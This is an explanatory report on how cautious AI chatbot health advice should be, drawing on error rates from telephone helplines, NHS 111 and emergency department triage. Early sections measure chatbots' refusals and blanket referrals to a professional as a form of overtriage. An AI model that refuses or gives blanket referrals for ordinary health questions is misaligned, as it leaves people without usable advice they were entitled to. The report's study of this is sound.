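# Calibrating caution in AI health advice with evidence from medical triage

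## Refusal, triage and the two kinds of error

Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Emergency departments, telephone helplines and online symptom checkers have done it for years. AI chatbots now do it too, because people describe their symptoms to them and ask what to do. In a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. A chatbot can mistakenly reassure someone who needs urgent care, or send someone who would have been fine at home to a doctor. More cautious advice makes the first mistake less common but the second more common.

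Suppose a man with asthma tells a chatbot that he has been wheezing all afternoon and that four doses from his inhaler have only partly relieved it, and asks what to do. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on a similar case, and clinicians have since disagreed about the right answer. The chatbot could refuse to assess him. It could give a blanket referral, telling him to see a doctor as it would tell anyone with any symptom. It could ask a question, such as whether he can finish a sentence without stopping for breath. It could give conditional advice, which depends on something he has to check or watch for, such as seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to the emergency department if the wheeze gets worse. Or it could give one plain recommendation, either home care or the emergency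 department now.

Outright refusal has become rare. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, counted an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and offered nothing of substance. The four models tested for this never refused in English, and the one that refused most did so in 0.44% of its answers overall. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) also counted replies that contained only disclaimers or general safety advice, and still found no refusals in 1,600 sampled outputs. Neither study tested triage, but ChatGPT Health also refused none of the 960 symptom queries that Ramaswamy and colleagues sent it.

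Advice to see a professional is common, by contrast. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 41 models on mental health questions and found that 95% of replies to patients and caregivers recommended consulting a professional. The share fell to 66% when the same cases came from a clinician. Both figures count any reply with a referral, even one that also gives a tailored answer, so 95% is only an upper limit on blanket referrals in that audit.

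### Who does triage already

Triage ends in a disposition, a recommendation about where the patient should go and how soon. On the telephone, a nurse usually gives it after working through questions on a screen. On England's NHS 111 line, however, call handlers without medical training take the first call and pass about half of callers to a clinician, typically a nurse, who rings back and triages them again, according to *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025). *A systematic review and 'best-fit' framework synthesis of contributory factors* (Poots, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of NHS 111 calls between 2023 and 2024 at more than 21 million.

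In an emergency department, the patients have already arrived, and a nurse decides who goes first when staff can't treat everyone at once. Undertriage delays the treatment of life-threatening illness. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains that overtriage takes scarce resources away from sicker patients and worsens crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

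Symptom checkers are online questionnaires that end with a recommendation about what care to seek. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) describes three limitations of these tools: nobody examines the patient, the software often has no access to the medical history, and the recommendation depends entirely on what the user types in. Some of the researchers worked for companies that sell symptom checkers or online consultations.

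A chatbot usually has the same handicaps, so the older error studies are relevant to it. Telephone triage is probably the closest match, since the nurse also has to decide from a description. Unlike a chatbot, though, a nurse can hear a caller struggling for breath and can book an appointment during the call. The emergency department studies are less applicable because the nurse there can look at the patient and take a blood pressure, and overtriage doesn't cause a needless journey when the patient is already at the hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that a tool with a notice saying it is not for diagnosis still works as a triage tool for the people who consult it, so the comparison also applies to chatbots with disclaimers.

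### Turning a reply into a triage level

To count errors, a researcher has to translate each reply into a level of urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues used four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department now. Telephone services often cut finer. The Japanese protocols in *Factors associated with undertriage in patients* have five levels, running from an ambulance at once, through hospital visits within 1, 6 and 24 hours, to no visit at all. On the four-level scale, the possible replies to the man with asthma come out like this:

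| Reply | Triage level | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None | What he does next |
| Blanket referral ("see a doctor") | Within weeks, or within 24 to 48 hours | How soon he takes it to mean |
| Question | None yet | His answer, and the advice that follows it |
| Conditional advice | The level of the main recommendation | Whether he checks, and what he finds |
| Home care | Monitor at home | Nothing |
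| Emergency department now | Emergency department now | Nothing |

Conditional advice causes the most trouble because chatbots give so much of it. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the ChatGPT Health cases on six other models and let them answer in ordinary prose. By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 answers made escalation depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question.

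One of those cases was a young man with type 1 diabetes and early signs of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The models told him to check his glucose and ketones at once, to get care the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not test. Two language models scored the replies, under instructions to rate the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. They often rated this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", one level too low, which counted as undertriage. Hua and colleagues instead sort replies into four actions: asking for information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. They count any same-day recommendation as urgent care, so their scheme would have scored the same advice as correct.

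Questions raise a similar problem. The NHS 111 online checker responded to a written case of acute glaucoma, an eye emergency, by recommending a call with an NHS 111 nurse. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* counted this as undertriage, although the nurse might have sent the patient straight to hospital. Hua and colleagues consider asking the right action whenever the facts do not yet determine the level of care. By contrast, the instructions in *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of medical answers, call for general guidance first when symptoms are vague, with at most one or two questions at the end, unless guidance without the missing facts would be unsafe.

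Many replies do several of these things at once. Hua and colleagues reproduce a chatbot's answer to someone who had written only that they felt dizzy. It advised sitting down and sipping water, then listed a dozen warning signs that should prompt an emergency call, and only at the end asked the questions that would have shown which advice applied. If a scorer assigns a single level to such an answer, that level is partly the scorer's choice.

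### Undertriage, overtriage and the rates that measure them

Undertriage is advice less urgent than the person needs, and overtriage is advice more urgent than the person needs. Either error can span one level of urgency or several, and an undertriage rate alone doesn't show how large the errors were. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two AI triage systems with the levels that hospitals had recorded on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. When one system undertriaged level 1 patients, it was almost always by a single level. The other put 45.1% of them at level 3 or a less urgent level.

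Much of the literature simplifies by drawing one line, say between urgent care and everything else. In an invented example, a thousand people ask about their symptoms, and 50 of them need urgent care.

| | Needs urgent care | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to urgent care | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not sent | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people asking who need urgent care (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity is the share of those needing urgent care whom the triage sends there (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of those not needing urgent care whom the triage does not send there (760 of 950, or 80%). The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 20%. Positive predictive value is the share of people sent who needed to go (40 of 230, or about 17%).

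That last figure is low, even though the triage is right four times out of five, because few of the people triaged need urgent care. If 500 out of a thousand people needed it, the same triage would send 400 of them correctly and 100 others needlessly, giving a positive predictive value of 80%. Real services also have low values. Sexton and colleagues found that, of the callers whom NHS 111's first handlers judged to need care within two hours, about 21% attended an emergency department in the 24 hours after the nurse's call. When chatbots are tested on vignettes, which are short written cases, whoever writes the vignettes decides how many are emergencies. Such a test can therefore measure sensitivity and specificity for those cases, but not the share of a chatbot's referrals that would be needless in ordinary use.

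A blanket referral tells all thousand people to see a doctor. If an appointment is soon enough for the 50 who are seriously ill, sensitivity is 100%, but specificity is zero because the advice overtriages everyone who could have stayed at home. If the 50 need a hospital tonight, the same advice may undertriage all of them.

In CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues score separately whether a person needs professional care and whether the need is urgent. Of the 269 held-out test items, 146 call for professional care, 51 of them urgently. A program that always answered "see a doctor", without saying when, would catch all 146 but give that advice needlessly on the other 123. It would also miss the urgency in all 51 urgent items.

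In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) work out the results of a harsher rule that sends everybody to the emergency department. Half of their 50 vignettes were emergencies, so the rule would catch all 25, send the other 25 patients needlessly and be 50% accurate. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 people, where one in twenty needs urgent care, it would be 5% accurate.

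The table has no row for refusals because a refusal gives no disposition. After a refusal, the man with asthma does whatever he would have done anyway. If 30 of the 50 seriously ill people would go to urgent care unprompted, and 95 of the other 950 would too, then refusing everybody has in effect a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. These numbers are also invented, and real ones have to come from studies of how people behave. Scoring each refusal of an emergency as a miss assumes that ill people stay at home, while leaving refusals out of the count assumes that they do no harm. Whether refusing is better than answering also depends on how bad each kind of error is.

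### Where the right answer comes from

Each of these rates depends on a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the correct disposition. Researchers have not settled on one. Poots and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of telephone triage and found that few defined safety; most measured whether the advice or care was appropriate. Nguyen and colleagues note that error rates differ significantly between studies that use different methods to find errors. Five standards are common.

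Three physicians independently labelled the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes using published guidelines, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Having a panel label vignettes is cheap and repeatable, and the set can include emergencies that would be rare in a sample of real calls. But the chatbot gets a tidy account that few patients would write, and close agreement within one panel does not guarantee that other doctors would agree. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had another physician review 15 contested answers, and that physician's own choice fell within the panel's accepted range on only six. They chose hard cases on purpose, so the result shows that labels can be disputed, but not how often.

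In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), trained callers posing as patients made 357 calls to 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, using seven scripted problems. Six of the scripts formed pairs that differed in a single fact, which the caller gave only if asked. In one pair, both scripts described a vomiting child, but in only one had he hit his head that afternoon. This design tests whether the person answering the call asks the right questions, which a vignette that supplies all the facts cannot test.

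The centres reached the right outcome in 58% of calls. A centre that told every caller to stay at home would have scored 57%, because home care was the right outcome in 204 of the 357 calls. Of the 153 calls that should have ended in a visit the same evening, 17 did. For practical reasons, no script described a case that needed immediate care, so the study cannot show how the centres would have handled the worst emergencies.

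Expert reviews of recorded calls assess the triage of real patients. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), 24 physicians rated 1,294 Danish calls on a seven-point scale from severe undertriage to severe overtriage. They found clinically relevant undertriage in 3.7% of calls handled by nurses on Copenhagen's 1813 helpline, or 10.3% when mild undertriage was included. Only one physician rated each call, and the raters tended to favour triage by their own profession, a bias the study could only partly correct for. Reviewers are also limited to the recorded conversation. If the nurse never asked about chest pain, the recording may not show whether the patient had any, and it cannot show how the patient fared afterwards.

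Researchers can instead link calls to hospital records and look for people who received low-urgency advice but were later found to be seriously ill. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod did this for the same Copenhagen helpline in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (2017). They counted a call as potential undertriage if the helpline offered neither a visit nor a hospital appointment, the caller rang the emergency number within two hours, and an ambulance took the patient to hospital for admission. They found 327 such calls, or 0.04% of the total.

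The gap between 0.04% and 3.7% is weak evidence that the helpline got worse between 2014 and 2016. The hospital standard leaves out people who waited three hours before ringing again, people whose own doctor admitted them, and people who died. The 0.04% may also be too low, because it divides the 327 by the helpline's 937,056 calls for the whole of 2014, while the abstract gives a study period of about six and a half weeks. If the 327 come from those weeks alone, the true share is several times higher.

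Hospital records can mislead in the other direction too. Sexton and colleagues warn that a patient's condition may have worsened after a sound decision, or that the patient may have gone to hospital for something else. In their study, 63% of the patients admitted to hospital after a nurse had judged them non-urgent went home within a day. The advice also affects who attends. Someone whom a nurse has reassured may stay at home with a real emergency and never appear in hospital records, and someone sent to hospital may not go. In one study covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of the patients whom an AI tool had triaged as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some may have been well enough not to go, and others may have ignored the advice.

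A stricter standard is whether the patient went on to need treatment. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* judged triage by whether callers needed emergency treatment, and one study in the review by Poots and colleagues checked whether ambulance crews had treated the patient or taken them to hospital. This standard is closer to what matters than attendance is, but it counts some good referrals as errors. A person with crushing chest pain should go to hospital even if the tests turn out clear and the doctors send them home untreated, yet a standard based on treatment would class that visit as overtriage.

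### The same misses as a small and a large percentage

Even with an agreed standard, the undertriage rate depends on the group used as the denominator. The invented triage above missed 10 people, who were 1% of everyone who asked, 1.3% of those it did not send to urgent care and 20% of those who were seriously ill. A study may call any of these its undertriage rate. Similarly, the 190 people referred needlessly were 19% of everyone who asked, 20% of those who did not need urgent care and 83% of those sent.

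A comparison across services can therefore rank them in the wrong order. If a second service has healthier callers, of whom only 10 in a thousand need urgent care, and it misses five of those 10, its undertriage is 0.5% of all callers, half that of the first service. But it misses 50% of the seriously ill callers, while the first service misses 20%.

Sexton and colleagues followed 98,946 people through NHS 111 and a call back from a nurse. Of these, 493 were advised that they needed care less urgently than within six hours, then arrived at an emergency department where staff rated them as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation. That is 0.5% of all calls, and 16.4% of the 3,003 patients who got such a rating. Measured by hospital admission instead, potential undertriage was 1.5% of all calls and 18.6% of the people admitted. Someone judging the safety of the whole system might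 reasonably start with the smaller figures, but a seriously ill caller has more reason to care about the larger ones. Some of these patients will have got worse after the call.

The Danish figure of 0.04% is also a share of all calls. Only about 40% of the helpline's calls ended in advice to stay at home or see a general practitioner, and under the study's definition hardly any others could count as a miss. Dividing the misses by only that 40% of calls roughly doubles the rate, to 0.09%. Neither figure is the share of seriously ill callers whom the helpline missed, which is unknown because nobody counted how many callers were seriously ill.

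North and Varkey, quoted by Poots and colleagues, studied hospital admissions after triage calls and argue that the rarity of deaths after such calls does not prove that triage is safe. If most calls concern minor illness, deaths would be rare even with poor triage. The same argument applies to any service whose users are mostly well. Among the invented thousand, telling everyone to stay at home would be right for 950 people and would miss all 50 who needed urgent care.

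## How often telephone triage gets it wrong

Estimates of how often telephone triage is safe range from 46% to 97%, and both figures come from the same review. In *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011) reviewed 34 studies of the phone lines people ring when their doctor's surgery is closed. They counted triage as unsafe if it could harm the patient by underestimating the urgency or failing to refer. In ten studies covering 4,934 ordinary callers, triage was safe 97% of the time on average. In five studies of real patients with highly urgent problems, it was safe 89% of the time. In ten other studies, callers pretended to have an urgent problem, and the advice was safe in only 46% of calls.

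The whole drop from 97% to 46% could come from counting only high-risk callers instead of all callers. Most callers have nothing urgent, so triage can hardly undertriage them. The review also counted overtriage as safe, so a telephone line that sent every caller to hospital would score 100% on either measure. Suppose that 5% of callers have a high-risk problem, that triage handles 46% of those safely, and that it never undertriages anyone else. Then 2.7% of all calls are unsafe and 97.3% are safe, so a single line could have produced both figures.

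Urgency doesn't explain the gap between 89% and 46%, because both figures are for urgent cases. Huibers and colleagues point out that the researchers who invented cases also fixed the right answer in advance, so any other answer counted as an error. Reviewers of real calls usually judge them afterwards, when several decisions may look defensible and an illness that sounded urgent has often turned out to be less so. The settings also differed. Six of the ten studies with invented cases tested emergency departments and urgent care centres, where answering the telephone may not have been anyone's main job. Results in the studies with invented cases ranged from 9% to 100%, so 46% can't be taken as the rate for any particular service.

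The reviewers think studies of real patients are the most valid, though they concede that test calls may be a more objective measure than medical records. For a caller with an urgent problem, the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

### Why the Dutch test calls went wrong

The Dutch study by Derkx and colleagues, in which trained callers posed as patients, is one of those ten. Call handlers reached the right outcome in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%. They were right between 94% and 100% of the time on the four scripts where home care was correct, but only 2%, 2% and 22% of the time on the three scripts that called for a visit the same evening.

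The main reason was that handlers asked too few of the necessary questions. A panel of general practitioners had agreed on the questions a handler must ask for each complaint, and handlers asked 21% of them on average. Nearly half of the questions they did ask were not on the list. When a caller reported a nosebleed, for instance, handlers often asked about allergies or high blood pressure, which might explain the bleeding but do not help to decide how urgent it is. Only the caller with the dangerous nosebleed had noticed several new bruises, which can be a sign of a blood disorder.

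Asking more questions did not guarantee better advice. The most thorough of the 17 centres asked 42% of the required questions, twice the average, but reached the right outcome in only 52% of its calls. Sometimes a handler learned the crucial fact but misjudged it. One handler who knew about the bruises told the caller there might be something wrong with the blood, then suggested seeing a doctor the following week. General practitioners rang back six callers who had a fever and had mentioned taking antimalarial tablets, and advised four of them to stay at home.

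Real calls go wrong in similar ways. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues listened to 31 calls about patients whom Copenhagen's helpline had potentially undertriaged. In one, an elderly woman described severe abdominal pain, and her breathing was audibly affected. The call handler decided she probably had a stomach infection and told her to take two paracetamol and rest. The woman later rang for an ambulance, and the emergency line treated the case as chest pain. On a standard scale of communication skills, 21 of the 31 calls were acceptable, so poor communication can't explain all the errors.

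Handlers probably miss the most urgent cases less often than the Dutch results suggest. Derkx and colleagues cite earlier evidence that handlers respond accurately to very urgent cases and do worse on moderately urgent ones, like those in the study's scripts. But callers depend most on good triage in moderate cases, since someone coughing up blood may not need to be told to go to hospital.

### Nurses and doctors on the Danish lines

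Graversen and colleagues could compare professions because Denmark ran two out-of-hours telephone systems in 2016. In the Central Denmark Region, general practitioners answered calls without decision software. In Copenhagen, nurses answered calls and had to use decision software, while physicians from various specialties took about a third of calls directly. The physicians who rated the recordings counted an error as clinically relevant if it was moderate or severe.

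| Who answered | Calls | Relevant undertriage | Relevant overtriage | Any undertriage | Any overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses with software | 430 | 3.7% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 23% |
| General practitioners | 423 | 7.3% | 4.3% | 17.8% | 11% |
| Physicians of various specialties | 441 | 6.1% | 8.2% | 17.8% | 20% |

Nurses undertriaged about half as often as general practitioners and overtriaged about twice as often. In total, nurses made relevant errors in 12.8% of calls and general practitioners in 11.6%, so the two groups seem to have been about equally accurate, with the nurses more cautious. The Copenhagen physicians overtriaged almost as much as the nurses, but their undertriage was much closer to that of the general practitioners, so their extra referrals apparently caught few of the people who needed one.

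A chatbot's developer could make the same distinction. Making a system more cautious should move its results from something like the general practitioners' row towards the nurses' row. If overtriage rises and undertriage hardly falls, the extra people the system sends for urgent care are mostly people who don't need it.

It is unclear why the nurses were more cautious. The software, their training or their longer calls may explain it. Their calls averaged 4 minutes 44 seconds, against 2 minutes 57 seconds for the general practitioners. The region also paid nurses by the hour and general practitioners by the service. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the nurses' risk of relevant undertriage runs from 28% to 93% of the general practitioners' risk, so the true difference could be slight. Bias in the ratings is a less likely explanation, because raters favoured their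 own profession and the panel included no nurses.

### A trial that counted deaths

Ratings and test calls assess the advice, but they don't show whether worse advice led to worse health. *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care* (Lattimer, George and colleagues, 1998) reports a randomised trial that investigated this. The year-long trial involved a group of 55 general practitioners in Wiltshire, England, who shared out-of-hours duty for 97,000 patients. The researchers paired matching evenings and weekends and randomly chose one of each pair for a nurse to assess callers using decision software. On the others, a receptionist passed each message to the doctor on duty, as usual. The service took 14,492 calls, and the nurses handled half of their calls without involving a doctor.

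No trial can prove that two services are exactly as safe as each other, so the team chose in advance how large a difference they would accept. They would call the nurse service equivalent if the number of deaths within seven days of a call was between 80% and 125% of that under the usual arrangement. They borrowed these limits from trials that test whether two versions of a drug act alike. Only the upper limit mattered in practice, since they wanted to know whether nurses did worse.

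In *A randomised controlled trial of nurse telephone triage in out of hours primary care* (1998), Lattimer's doctoral thesis on the trial, the counts are 67 deaths under the usual arrangement and 58 with nurses. After a small adjustment for the number of calls, adding a quarter to the 67 gave an upper limit of 83. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the nurse service was 75 deaths. Since 75 is below 83, Lattimer and colleagues declared the two services equivalent. (Huibers and colleagues report the death rates of this trial the wrong way round, and describe the difference as significant.)

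The trial's definition of equivalence allowed up to 16 or 17 extra deaths a year in a population of 97,000. The calculation also treated the 67 deaths as exact, although chance affected that number too. The thesis compares the two arms directly, and at worst the data are compatible with an excess of 0.13 percentage points among patients who called, on a usual rate of 0.66%, or about a fifth more deaths. A large excess is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

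The choice of limit changed the conclusion about emergency department attendance. In the thesis, Lattimer used a fixed limit of 0.35 percentage points for every outcome. Patients attended the emergency department after 5.7% of calls with nurses and 5.4% without, and the excess could have been as high as 1.04 points, so Lattimer concluded that equivalence was uncertain. The same attendances were equivalent under the 25% limit used in the journal article. For deaths, the fixed limit was more lenient than the 25% limit, because adding 0.35 points to a rate of 0.66% would raise deaths by about half.

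Deaths are also a crude measure of triage. The 125 people who died had a mean age of 83, and some of them would have died whatever the advice. If a nurse had missed appendicitis in a young man who recovered after a late operation, the death count would not have changed. Lattimer and colleagues accept that nurses may have given only advice to some patients who should have been in hospital. However, there were fewer emergency admissions within three days with nurses (428) than without them (507).

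The nurses also passed calls on to doctors, including every call about a baby under one year old and almost all second calls about the same patient on the same day. Any caller who wanted a doctor could have one.

### NHS 111, first step and second step

On England's NHS 111 line, call handlers without clinical training take the first call and ask questions from a program called NHS Pathways. According to Sexton and colleagues, the handlers send about 24% of calls straight to emergency care and 8% to a general practice, dentist or pharmacy, and give self-care advice in 15%. Clinicians at local urgent care providers then reassess about half of the callers, using different software, and set a new level of urgency. Callers give up before reaching anyone in nearly 18% of calls, according to Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111*.

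In earlier work on these calls, the same team found that clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of cases and raised it in about 12%. In their 2025 study, Sexton and colleagues examined whether the clinicians were right to do so. They linked 98,946 calls that had gone through both steps to hospital records and checked who attended an emergency department within 24 hours of the clinician's call.

Call handlers caught more of the people who attended. At the six-hour level, which counts everyone judged to need care within six hours or sooner, their sensitivity was 93.5%, against 80.4% for clinicians. Clinicians raised far fewer false alarms. At the one-hour level, their specificity was 97.7%, against 65.4% for call handlers. These two comparisons draw the line in different places, so nobody achieved a sensitivity of 93.5% together with a specificity of 65.4%. The study's counts give both measures,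 at least approximately, for two of the levels:

| Judged to need care within | Who judged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of those flagged who attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Call handler | 47% | 65% | 24% |
| 1 hour | Clinician | 19% | 98% | 67% |
| 2 hours | Call handler | 78% | 30% | 21% |
| 2 hours | Clinician | 49% | 87% | 46% |

The clinicians' reassessment reduced the number of people rated urgent at the two-hour level by about 45,000 among those who did not attend and about 5,400 among those who did. That is roughly eight false alarms removed for each attender who lost an urgent rating.

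This standard favours the clinicians, because they spoke to the patient last and advice affects who attends, but their sensitivity was still lower. Patients don't always follow the advice, though. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) found that 11% of callers advised to look after themselves or seek primary care went to an emergency department anyway.

The ratings that hospital staff gave on arrival are a better guide to who was seriously ill. Of the patients with the two most urgent ratings, the clinicians had judged that 16.4% could wait more than six hours, while the call handlers had judged that only 5.3% (159 people) could. So the second step removed most of the false alarms but tripled the misses among the sickest patients who arrived.

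When Sexton and colleagues counted a call as potential undertriage if the patient either had such a rating or was later admitted, they found 1,725 such calls, or 1.7% of the sample. These numbers don't cover all of NHS 111, because the sample leaves out callers whom the handlers sent directly to emergency care or told to look after themselves. The numbers therefore exclude undertriaged callers in the self-care group and correct referrals in the emergency group.

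*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* follows 40,261 adults from their first call to NHS 111 in and around Yorkshire, whatever advice they received. Within 30 days, 3% of them had died or needed organ support. Triage had arranged an ambulance or urgent assessment for 74.2% of this group, missing about a quarter, and its specificity was 61.5%. Of the 24,335 callers advised to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, 310 (1.3%) died or needed organ support. Some of them may have sounded well when they rang, because COVID-19 can worsen after a week.

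### The spread between clinicians

Rates of potential undertriage differ widely between clinicians. Sexton and colleagues studied 253 clinicians at three providers, all using the same software, and adjusted for the patient's age, sex, neighbourhood and main symptom, the time and length of the call, and the provider. They found that the odds of potential undertriage were about 8 times as high at the high end of the middle 95% of clinicians as at the low end when they judged it by hospital ratings, and about 16 times as high when they judged it by admissions. If a typical clinician undertriaged 1.5% of calls, a 16-fold difference in odds would mean rates of roughly 0.4% at the low end and 6% at the high end.

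The odds of undertriage at one provider were five to seven times those at another, although both employed a similar mix of staff. The patient's characteristics mattered little by comparison. When the team judged undertriage by admissions, calls of under five minutes had 1.66 times the odds of calls lasting 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps because the clinician had skipped some of the software's questions.

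Some of this variation may come from differences between patients that the model could not capture. Even so, the variation makes "as safe as a nurse" a vague standard. A chatbot with a 3% miss rate would be safer than some of these clinicians and several times more dangerous than others. All its users would also face that rate, whereas a careless nurse affects only her own callers.

### Which figures can serve as a benchmark

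A figure is a fair benchmark for a chatbot only if we can score the chatbot in the same way and on similar people. The review's 97% is not a fair benchmark, because a chatbot could match it by sending everyone to hospital or by attracting users who are mostly well. The 0.04% that Gamst-Jensen and colleagues report is even less suitable, because they started with 939 calls that met their already narrow definition and then excluded 612, including calls about psychiatric complaints and febrile seizures in children.

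The call handlers' sensitivity of 93.5% is for a first step that is backed up by a clinician. Sexton and colleagues conclude that this step's poor specificity rules it out as a service on its own. Usually no nurse reviews a chatbot's advice to go to hospital, so a chatbot that works alone is better compared with the clinicians' final decision, which missed 16.4% of the very urgent patients who arrived at hospital. That comparison would require hospital records for the chatbot's users, and it would still leave out anyone who stayed at home because of the chatbot's wrong advice.

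The nurses' results in Denmark, 3.7% relevant undertriage and 9.1% relevant overtriage, are probably the most usable benchmark for chatbots. Physicians could rate a random sample of real chatbot conversations on the same seven-point scale. The two rates should be reported together, since a chatbot can improve either one by worsening the other. Both rates are shares of all calls, so they also depend on how ill the callers are. It would be safest to have the same physicians rate nurse calls and chatbot conversations about similar complaints, without telling them which is which. Graversen and colleagues excluded frequent callers and calls with language difficulties, so the chatbot sample would have to exclude them too. Otherwise, the chatbot might score worse just because its sample included them.

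The Dutch scripts would be a good test for a chatbot, but the human handlers' scores would be a poor pass mark. A tester could give the chatbot only the caller's opening words and reveal each further fact when it asks. A chatbot that told everyone to come in that evening would get every urgent script right and easily beat the handlers on those. It would be harder to get both scripts in a pair right, by telling the vomiting child who has hit his head to come in and the one who has not to stay at home. The Dutch handlers almost never did this for the vomiting child or the nosebleed, and they could have done so in at most about a fifth of attempts with the feverish adult.

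The Wiltshire trial provides a method to copy but not an error rate. Lattimer and colleagues calculated that they needed 5,455 patients in each arm to test their 25% limit. About 1% of their callers died within a week. A chatbot with younger and healthier users would need a much larger trial to show the same thing about deaths, because fewer users would die.

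## How often emergency department triage gets it wrong

Emergency department nurses can examine the patient, unlike nurses on a telephone line, but their triage is still often wrong. At 21 Californian hospitals, nurses assigned medium or low priority to about a third of the adults who needed critical treatment. They also rated 28.9% of all adult patients as more urgent than the care those patients later received seemed to justify.

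### One patient on a five-level scale

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) lists four questions for the nurse to answer in order. Suppose the man with asthma, still wheezing after four doses from his inhaler, goes to hospital.

The nurse first considers whether he needs lifesaving treatment immediately. If he needed a breathing tube, he would be level 1 and she would stop there. He can talk, so she considers whether he is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. Wheezing and speaking only two or three words at a time are possible signs of distress. If the distress looks mild or moderate, she checks his breathing rate and oxygen level before deciding whether to assign level 2. In this example,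 she decides against it.

Next she predicts how many types of resource the staff will use before they can decide where he should go. Blood tests count as one resource however many there are, an X-ray is another, and medicine breathed in as a mist from a nebuliser is a third. Tablets and a physical examination don't count. Two or more resources mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. A nebuliser and steroid tablets would put him at level 4, and adding a chest X-ray would put him at level 3. If he felt fine and had only lost his inhaler, he would be level 5.

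Finally, she looks at his vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen level below 92% should make her consider level 2 again. His heart rate is 112, but the handbook also tells her to allow for medication, and an asthma inhaler can speed up the heart. Two nurses could reasonably disagree about his level. In studies that the Emergency Nurses Association cites, nurses chose the correct level 59% of the time.

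The Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, also has five levels but does not count resources. The nurse picks a flowchart for the patient's main problem and selects the signs that apply, which determine the level (van Veen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2008, *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*). Each level also has a target waiting time, from immediate treatment to four hours, whereas the Emergency Severity Index sets none.

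### Five million adult visits

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 5,315,176 adult visits to Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. There were too many records to review by hand, so the team wrote rules that compared the triage level the nurse assigned with the care the patient later received. "Critical intervention" in the table covers treatment such as a ventilator or certain emergency drugs.

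| Level given | Undertriage if the patient | Overtriage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Used fewer than two resources and had no critical intervention |
| 2 | Had a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival | Used fewer than two resources |
| 3 | Had a critical intervention | Used fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Used two or more resources, had any listed intervention or entered hospital | Used no resources |
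| 5 | Used any resource, had any listed intervention or entered hospital | Not possible |

By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. About two-thirds of the undertriage probably mattered little clinically, as when a level 4 patient had both a blood test and an X-ray. The researchers found what they call meaningful undertriage in 1.1% of all visits, mostly among patients at level 3 or 4 who had a critical intervention.

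The error is much larger as a share of seriously ill patients, as it was for the telephone lines. Nurses put 65.9% of the patients who had a critical intervention at level 1 or 2 and gave the other 34.1% a less urgent level. Some of those 34.1% had strokes that needed clot-dissolving treatment and were waiting at level 4. Among patients who did not have a critical intervention, nurses gave 83.4% a level less urgent than 2 (the specificity).

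Many of the misses were less dramatic. In about a fifth of the meaningful undertriage cases, the critical intervention was concentrated dextrose, a sugar solution for low blood sugar. Some of these patients may have been fine when the nurse saw them, because blood sugar can fall while a patient with diabetes waits without food. Sax and colleagues suggest that a more urgent triage level might still have helped, because staff could have checked their glucose or fed them sooner.

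Nurses did better with the sickest patients. Of those who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival, nurses assigned 39.1% to level 1, 46.8% to level 2 and 14.1% to level 3 or lower.

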